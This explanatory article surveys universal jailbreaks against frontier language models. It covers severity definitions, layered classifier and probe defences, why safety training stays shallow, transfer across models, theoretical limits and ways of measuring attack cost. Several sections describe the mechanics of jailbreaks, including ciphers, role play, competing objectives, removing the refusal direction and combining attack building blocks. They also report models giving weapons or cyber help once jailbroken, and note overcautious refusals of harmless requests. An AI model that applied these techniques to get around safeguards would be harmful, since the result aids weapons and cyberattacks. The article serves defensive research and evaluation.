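# Universal jailbreaks against frontier language models: why they persist and how attack effort scales with capability

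## What universal jailbreaks are and what they get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the model should refuse. The safeguards are the safety training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, the separate systems that check its inputs and outputs, and the rules about who may use it. Many jailbreaks obtain an answer to one forbidden question and fail when the question changes, but an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, with little or no change, on a wide range of harmful requests.

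Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests advanced models), contrasted a one-off toxic remark with a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information. Consistency matters to a non-expert who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon, the case Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) considered in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Such a person has many questions, can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, and needs specific instructions rather than textbook knowledge. A trick that works on one question in ten leaves them stuck, but one that works on nearly all of them effectively gives them a model with no safeguards. The worry is greatest for frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, because they can give the most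 help.

### Minor, narrow and universal

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. The company published the post at the end of June, when it brought back its Claude Fable 5 model after a suspension over a reported jailbreak. The scheme depends on how Anthropic tunes its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check an exchange and block it if it looks harmful. Anthropic sets them to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a band of requests that are probably fine, which it calls the safety margin. Users therefore have some reasonable requests refused. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

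A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin or, sometimes, the ambiguous zone. A narrow harmful jailbreak gives access to one specific harmful behaviour, so Anthropic typically rates its severity as low to moderate. A universal jailbreak gives access to an entire class of harmful behaviours.

The June incident shows how this sorting works. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic reran the tasks on weaker models, found that they could do the same, and classed the jailbreak as minor. That may well be right, but Anthropic was judging its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object to developers grading the severity of jailbreaks themselves, because they have a reason to grade low.

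In a follow-up post, Anthropic treated the categories as a matter of degree. Its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks includes a score for breadth, which is zero if the technique works on only a single vulnerability and rises with the number of distinct targets and tasks. The other three scores cover uplift (how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have), how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily someone could get hold of it. If the uplift is zero, the scoring stops there. A very broad jailbreak can therefore be trivial if it unlocks only what free tools already do. Even a narrow jailbreak can be serious, for example if it reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software.

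### How far a jailbreak reaches

People call a jailbreak "universal" for several kinds of breadth. Most commonly, they mean that it works on nearly all questions within one harm area, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues use the word this way.

A jailbreak may also work across harm areas, so that the same technique works for both explosives and hacking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the non-profit FAR.AI, looked for this across five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Jailbreaks assembled at random from known techniques mostly worked in a single area, while those assembled by an experienced tester more often worked in three or more. Jailbreaks that work in one area can fail in others partly because developers defend the areas unequally. Davies described a model that took his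 team hours to break on biological misuse and minutes on other harmful topics.

Some jailbreaks also work across models from different developers, which is usually called transfer. Transfer depends less on a prompt's exact wording than on the method behind it. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to do poorly, since developers patch the ones that circulate, so they rebuilt each method in a new form. Some methods then raised the success rate on both of the weaker models tested and in every harm area. Others helped with some models or harm areas but did little with the rest.

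A jailbreak can have any of these kinds of reach without the others. For example, a jailbreak that gets one company's model to answer every biology question may fail on hacking questions and on a competitor's model.

### What counts as universal, and what "none found" means

There is no common threshold for how many queries a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain". A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, defined it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* as one that works on a majority of queries, but in their test it had to work on all of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered a reward for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions, while its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required only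 five.

| Who set the test | What a jailbreak must do to count as universal |
|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | Answer all ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Answer all ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt, from a clean chat |
| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | Answer all eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
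| OpenAI, April 2026 | Answer all five biosafety questions with one prompt, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation |
| Anthropic on Fable 5, June 2026 | Unblock an entire class of harmful behaviours |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Succeed on at least 75% of 72 test requests in at least one of five harm areas |

The choice of definition can determine whether a report counts any universal jailbreaks at all. When Cunningham and colleagues had people attack Anthropic's older classifiers, the attackers found 13 jailbreaks that answered more than five of the eight questions, but only four that answered all eight. FAR.AI requires 75%, or six out of eight, so the same results could be reported as 13 universal jailbreaks or as four. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different questions and graded the answers differently. For a later version of the classifiers, the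 counts were five and zero. A stricter definition makes it easier to report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, so such a report is less reassuring.

The result also depends on how much detail the answers must contain. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, nobody got the guarded model to answer all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best attempt got six answers.

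Whether a search finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who is searching and what methods they use. Cunningham and colleagues counted zero for their later system, but a footnote in their paper reports that expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed prompts and left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they acknowledge can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore gives a lower bound on cost, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), accordingly reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Five days after that announcement, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with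 cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI and is a co-author of the leaderboard. The two statements are compatible because the lower bound applies to only one kind of search, and another kind could still succeed.

Much of the public dispute over Fable 5 came from the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the safeguards). It defined a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, which leaves out biology. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model, and Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counted eleven known jailbreaks that worked on the first day, according to tests by the security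 vendor 0DIN. A model can have eleven working jailbreaks and no known universal one, but the count alone doesn't show whether this was true of Fable 5, because that depends on how much each jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

### The layers a request meets

Most frontier models are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's computers and users reach them through an app or a programming interface. This lets the developer add checks around the model.

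The first layer of defense is limiting who can use a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, but at first it gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model and fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

A request that clears the access rules meets an input classifier, which can block it before the model answers. If the request passes, the model may still decline because of its safety training. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears. In the design by Sharma and colleagues, this classifier estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can cut the answer off partway. The team trained both classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, the model refused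 over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. These attempts came from a prepared set, which is easier to stop than a person who keeps trying.

Separate checks on the input and the output can miss harmful exchanges, because a request and an answer can each look harmless alone but be harmful together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the request. They also added probes on the model's internal state. At each step of writing, a model produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds them up, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the model has already computed the activations, the check takes almost no extra compute. In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and passes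 anything suspicious to a stronger check that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The first stage can tolerate more false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning that users never see in full, and developers can monitor that too. Timm and colleagues recommend doing so because the reasoning may show that a model is about to comply even when the final answer is in code or another language. They also point out that the reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style, so an attacker has less control over it.

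The last layer works after the conversation ends. The developer searches stored exchanges for patterns of misuse and can then shut down an attack that got through. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 for this purpose, and conceded that the policy had real drawbacks with customers.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the combination defence in depth, meaning that each layer limits the damage when another fails. An attacker therefore needs a prompt that gets past both the model and the classifiers on most requests, preferably without leaving evidence that someone notices later. Software bugs can also make the layers fail. During the tests by Sharma and colleagues, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a bug that let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the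 answer.

Open-weight models lack nearly all of these protections. Anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't screen requests with a classifier or suspend an account. The downloaded model still has its safety training, but an attacker can remove it by altering the parameters. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to unlock. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, though it may not last if someone trains the model further. Open-weight models remain usable after their safeguards are removed. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, for example, generated many of their harmful test requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro,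 an open-weight Chinese model. UK AISI found in 2026 that this model performs about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before it.

### From 2023 to 2026

Early jailbreaks were handmade and brittle. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search on small open models to find an attack that worked across many requests and transferred to commercial systems. It succeeded on up to 84% of requests against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2, and 2.1% against Claude. The researchers doubted that repairing models after the fact would be enough, since image-recognition systems had remained vulnerable to similar attacks despite years of work on defences. Developers responded in part by adding safeguards around the model. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with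 Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with a multilayered system for ChatGPT Agent that July. But in December 2025 UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* recorded vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, and in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's fixed prompts in July 2026, Timm and colleagues attributed this to more than a year of repeated work on these safeguards.

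## Why safety training does not remove them

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large amount of text. This gives the model most of its knowledge, including knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers then train it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This safety training changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so an attacker only needs a prompt the model hasn't learned to refuse.

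Researchers have offered several overlapping explanations for why such prompts keep turning up. Much of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of most frontier models.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two failures of safety training, and later work still starts from them. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful as well as safe, and they penalise it for refusing harmless requests. An attacker can exploit this by adding harmless-looking instructions that the model would have to break to refuse, so its training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. *Jailbroken* traces the conflict to the training objective itself. The objective for InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4, also penalises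 the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version, so training must always trade safety against staying close to that version.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation, which occurs because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does. A model may learn to read a cipher or an uncommon language in pretraining, and then follow harmful requests written in it because safety training never taught the model to refuse them in that form.

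Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building attacks based on them. They ran 30 methods against GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 requests from the developers' red-teaming. Most of the simple attacks worked on fewer than half of the requests. Combinations did much better, with the best getting GPT-4 to give on-topic answers to 94% of the requests and another getting Claude to do so for 84%. On a new set of 317 requests, at least one of the three best attacks worked on 96% of them for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

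The control experiments are better evidence of why jailbreaks work than the success rates are. One attack relied on instructions that conflicted with refusing. When the researchers reversed those instructions to remove the conflict, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but other kinds of attack still worked. Claude also refused a harmless request presented as role play, which suggests that it had learned to avoid the format rather than the harm.

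This evidence is indirect. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data or the models' internals, and they counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for failure were not well enough understood.

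Mismatched generalisation remains a productive source of jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers. Claude Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that the weaker Haiku 4.5 couldn't, much as GPT-4 had followed encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand. Wei and colleagues had predicted that safety training would have more to cover as models learned more skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives uncommon languages as an example of inputs that safeguards may not cover.

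Classifiers that run outside the model now block many of the jailbreaks that safety training doesn't stop. Most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never got past Anthropic's biology classifier, but a few did. The automated technique that UK AISI introduced in February 2026 got past it at least 92% of the time.

Developers have also worked on competing objectives directly. They can train a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to reason about conflicts between the two before it answers. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI recommend both, and report that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings, since longer reasoning gives a model more chance to detect a manipulative framing. These measures reduce the conflict between objectives but don't end it, because developers still want a helpful model and count false refusals against it.

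Wei and colleagues also concluded that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. For example, a filter can't flag a harmful request written in a cipher it can't decode. The probes described in the previous section partly meet this standard because they use the large model's own processing of the request.

### Shallow refusal

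Safety training may be shallow even for the requests it covers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The paper compared versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with and without safety training. The safety-trained versions began about 96% of their answers to harmful requests with a stock refusal phrase.

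Those opening phrases prevented many harmful answers even in the Llama model without safety training. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal, the share that were harmful fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing don't usually go on to help. So safety training can look successful even if it teaches a model little more than to start with a refusal.

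Qi and colleagues tested for this shortcut by giving the trained and untrained models the same harmful answers and comparing their predictions token by token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as the probabilities differ. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted much the same continuation as the untrained one. As the harmful opening grew longer, the chance that a trained model would continue the answer rose from near zero to over 50%.

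Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful instructions and then change their minds, so the training data contains few late refusals. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself produces. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever trained to recover from one. Language models also tend to continue a text the way it began. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) formalizes this tendency as an assumption and proves that, under it, training mainly changes the predictions for early tokens and leaves later ones close to the original model's.

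*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow, but developers can reduce this shallowness by changing how they train. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, which often made the models meaningfully more robust to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed harmful text at each position. Total suppression was roughly three times as strong as with a standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, it was 2.7 times as strong.

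Wei and colleagues suggested building in human values from pretraining onwards. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tries a version of this but still calls deep alignment an open challenge. It isn't clear how much of the problem remains in the best-defended frontier models, because the detailed measurements come from small open models.

### What refusal rests on inside a model

A second kind of fragility may lie in the model's activations. These are lists of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of change across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal in the chat models it studied. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If this were true of refusal in general, safety training would have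 created something close to a single on/off control for it.

Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons and those made because a request was unclear, and found that they have different directions but share a common core. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that controls refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The best candidate accounted for only 4% of refusals on new requests.

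Refusal can be widely distributed inside a model and still break easily in one place. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found this in the small models it examined, where the only compact weak point it identified was the start of the response. This fits the findings on shallowness and suggests that spreading refusal across more internal features wouldn't be enough if training still concentrated its effect on the opening words.

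*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) measured a model's activations along one refusal-related axis and found that their average position tracked how often jailbreaks succeeded, with a correlation of 0.94 across the states it compared. The axis could be a good indicator of jailbreak success without being the whole mechanism behind it.

A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) reviews evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal without removing the representation of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this representation becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. If these findings hold, many jailbreaks succeed because the model fails to act on information it has. Defenders can use a probe to detect that information and block the answer even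 when the model doesn't refuse.

### Why the same jailbreak works on different models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that many jailbreaks exploit something more general than an accident of one model's training. If so, a new model may be vulnerable to them too. They tested 20 open-weight models from three families on 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. To measure how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found which other prompts lay closest to each one in each model's activations, and counted how often the two models agreed.

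When two models had very similar representations, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When the researchers made certain pairs more similar, transfer between them increased, which is better evidence that similarity causes transfer than the correlation alone. Angell and colleagues conclude that the flaw is more fundamental than gaps in safety training and lies in how models represent their inputs. They recommend safeguards outside the model.

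A much more controlled experiment limits how much this account can explain. Angell and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in data, size and training all at once. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time. They did three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of data, then gave two copies of each resulting model the same safety training with the examples in a different order. This produced 150 models. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and measured how closely any two models agreed on which prompts worked.

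| What the two models share | Correlation in which prompts work |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining on the same data changed the pattern of weaknesses almost as much as switching to different data. Even repeating a run from the same random starting point produced models whose weaknesses matched the originals' only slightly more closely than those of models from separate runs did. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another run in only 27% of pairs.

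These results conflict with Angell's less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.78 between models that share neither data nor a pretraining run is still high. Chang and colleagues also tested the top tenth of prompts from one model on others. These prompts worked only about 7% less often on a model from a separate run with the same data, and about 8% less often on one with different data. So strong jailbreaks tend to stay strong, though their exact ranking depends partly on chance. Retraining a model changes how well particular jailbreaks work without removing its weaknesses, so the developer has to test again. However, the largest models in the experiment had only a billion parameters, and nobody has repeated it at frontier scale.

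### What theory rules out

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) tried to prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that no amount of safety training could be enough. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can shrink the weight of the bad part, but if any weight remains, some prompt can bring the bad behavior back.

The argument resembles ordinary updating on evidence. Each sentence of a prompt that is more typical of the bad part than of the good part shifts the odds towards the bad part. In a simplified version, the bad part starts with weight α and each such sentence multiplies its odds by e^β, where β measures how easy the two parts are to tell apart. The odds become even after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. With β equal to 1 and a starting weight of one in a million, that takes 14 sentences. If safety training makes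 the starting weight a million times smaller, or one in a trillion, the number of sentences only doubles, to 28.

The theorem assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture, that the two parts stay distinguishable as the prompt grows, and that the attacker can write a long enough prompt. It also covers only the model itself, with no classifier monitoring the exchange. The theorem would not apply to a behaviour whose probability training had reduced to exactly zero, but there is no known way to do this for everything a developer wants to forbid.

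Filters face a different limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model. Roughly, a prompt can contain a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The paper also identifies a setting in which filtering outputs is intractable. These results formalize the concern behind safety-capability parity, and they matter because developers prefer small classifiers that need little compute.

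Both results leave open whether a universal jailbreak takes fifteen minutes or years to find. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt exists, but the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length, and an attacker who can't see inside the model doesn't know which sentences will make the unwanted behavior more likely. Ball and colleagues show that the worst case is bad, but not that the models people use are close to it. A developer can also respond in ways the theorems don't cover, such as refusing whole categories of strange-looking prompts or suspending accounts that keep sending them.

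### The size of the attack space

Developers can't test every prompt, or even every combination of known tricks. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public sources. These include 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions that strengthen an attack, 17 ways of transforming the content, and 6 follow-up messages. Each addition can be present or absent, so the additions alone give about two million possibilities (2 to the power of 21). Together, the building blocks give more than 100 million valid combinations.

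FAR.AI tested 1,000 randomly chosen combinations. Against Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI's flagship model, 63 were universal jailbreaks in at least one harm area. If the sample is roughly representative, millions of the remaining combinations would also work, too many for a developer to block one at a time. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies add even more possibilities.

The huge number of combinations is a little misleading, though, because most are variations on the same few weaknesses. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations by hand using a small set of effective building blocks, and 385 of them were universal against Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks did best on the same models and in the same harm areas as the random ones (a rank correlation of 0.93), which suggests that the expert exploited existing weaknesses more effectively but didn't find new kinds.

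This structure also helps defenders, because a safeguard that recognises harmful content in the answer can stop thousands of combinations at once, however the attacker wrapped the request. The same 1,500 combinations produced no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The space is too large for developers to patch prompts one by one or verify that none work, but they can still make working prompts rare.

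### When harmful and legitimate requests look alike

Some requests are hard to handle even when nobody disguises them. A security engineer looking for flaws in a company's software and a criminal planning to break into it may type the same words. Anthropic classifies requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous for this reason. More training on the text of such requests can't teach a model to identify who is asking, because the text doesn't include that information.

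When Timm and colleagues built their test, they wanted requests that were harmful whatever the user's stated purpose, and asked two specialists to review each one. The reviewers mostly agreed on biology, cyber, and radiological and nuclear topics. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives, because procedures and materials in those fields overlap with industrial and educational uses. If specialists disagree about whether a request is harmful, a developer lacks reliably labeled examples for training a model to refuse it.

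However, ambiguity doesn't explain most of the jailbreaks FAR.AI found. When its researchers made the same requests without a jailbreak, every model classified almost all of them as harmful and refused them, including those about chemistry and explosives.

Where the ambiguity is real, a developer has to decide which mistakes to accept. In response to the Amazon report on Fable 5, for example, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Restricting access based on who the user is, as with Mythos 5, can reduce the problem, but it doesn't help with a model that anyone can use.

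### What developers could have fixed

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. It has an interest in saying so, since its own models get jailbroken, but the theoretical results also suggest this, and UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Even if every model has some jailbreak, that doesn't excuse a developer for leaving a well-known one in place.

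*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports on FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request that the team made directly, in areas including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The team then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on all of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort.

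The jailbreak was public and DeepSeek could have tested the new model against it before release, so none of the deeper explanations is needed to account for this. Struppek and colleagues rightly stress that nobody can patch an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which makes testing before release more important. But they ran their attacks through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could still have added a classifier. Fortune (2025) had already reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and that all of them worked.

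Blocking that one prompt would have helped DeepSeek very little. The FAR.AI team also developed two attacks of its own, in 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. An attacker who found the public jailbreak blocked might have been delayed by less than an hour. The model lacked a defence that worked against whole classes of attack, though other developers had already publicly described such defences and deployed them.

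Timm and colleagues built their minimum standard around this distinction. To meet it, a model must resist readily available attacks using methods already in production elsewhere, but it need not be impossible to jailbreak. By that measure, several of the failures they found in July 2026 were matters of engineering and priorities. The effort can be uneven even within one company. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four harm areas the newer model had about as many as the old one, or more.

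## How the effort to find one is measured

Every model probably has a universal jailbreak, but a developer can still make it difficult to find. OpenAI aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding one in its models. The cost to jailbreak is the average number of hours or dollars an attacker would spend before finding one. UK AISI measures it by timing its own experts, while FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would pay for queries to the model.

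### Hours of expert work

UK AISI has an experienced red-teamer attack a model and records how long that person takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its main comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

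However, the 40-fold rise compares two different kinds of work. For the first model, the red-teamer found and applied a vulnerability that was already public. For the second, the red-teamer had to develop a new jailbreak. The rise is still real progress, because many more people can look up an attack than invent one, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop something similar. But the gain depends on the new jailbreak staying private. If someone published it and the developer had not yet blocked it, the next attacker might need only minutes.

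Davies, who presented these results for the institute, added two more comparisons. His team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This gap of about 30-fold within a single model is nearly as large as the gap between the two models released six months apart, so a figure for how hard a model is to jailbreak means little unless the kind of harm is also given. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours.

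UK AISI gives two reasons why the same model can be harder to jailbreak for some kinds of misuse than for others. Developers build some classifiers to catch only one kind of misuse, which leaves other kinds with less protection. Topics with few harmless uses are also easier to block, because blocking them affects fewer legitimate users. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its robustness, and it attributes the gap between developers mostly to how much each one invests in defences.

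More recently, in a spring 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check how well the final version held up because of a configuration problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that OpenAI was offering the model to the public while relying on safeguards that might not be good enough.

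The six hours it took to find a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse is close to the longest times UK AISI had reported for biology in 2025. OpenAI may have extended its stronger protection to a second area, but the comparison is loose because the testers' methods change too. Davies said his team responds to any progress in defence with more sophisticated attacks. The same model might therefore take less time to break a year later, and two models that take equally long to break in tests a year apart may not be equally well defended.

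Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and there are other reasons to agree. It includes only the expert's work on a particular model, not the years they spent learning to find jailbreaks. Luck also affects the result, and UK AISI reports only one time for each model in its main comparison. If an attacker had the same chance of success in every minute of a search, about one search in ten would end within a tenth of the average time, so a single quick success could make a fairly strong model look weak.

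### FAR.AI's test of four models

An automated search depends less on one person's skill and luck, and it can apply the same attacks to every model. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI reported testing four flagship models this way: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They used the 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed combinations of jailbreak techniques described in the previous section.

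The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five harm areas. Half were the technical requests that specialists had reviewed, and the rest were less technical and plainly harmful. Trying every combination on every request with all four models would have taken more than two million runs, so the researchers worked in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area, then tried those that worked on at least half of them on 24 new requests. They tested the combinations that passed this second stage on all 72 requests, applying the 75% pass mark for a universal jailbreak.

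Three automated graders scored each answer. The first judged whether the model had complied and the second whether the answer was on topic. The third compared the answer with a checklist of harmful details and required at least half of them, so a friendly opening followed by generalities would fail. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. One that began with a refusal could still count if useful instructions followed.

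The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Total spending per jailbreak found was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. No combination jailbroke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These two models first ran at a medium reasoning setting, while the other two ran at a high one. The lower setting should have made them easier to jailbreak, so it can't explain why they did better.

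The dollar figure depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. Expert design raised the share of combinations that were universal from 6% to 77% against Grok 4.5, and from under 2% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with that expert's experience would expect to find one that works after only one or two tries. The queries would cost very little, but that figure would leave out the time the expert had spent learning which techniques work.

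A jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one area cost an average of $58. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew out harmful information in every area tested. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

### From counts to an expected cost

An average of money spent per jailbreak found doesn't quite match an attacker's position. The attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those in the count may be small variations on a single idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is approximately:

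cost to jailbreak ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

A candidate is one combination of techniques, and an attempt is one use of it on one harmful request. The price per attempt depends on what the developer charges and how much text the model reads and writes. The number of candidates an attacker must test depends on how rare working jailbreaks are. Each candidate needs several attempts because a jailbreak that works once may not work reliably, but a sensible attacker drops bad candidates early.

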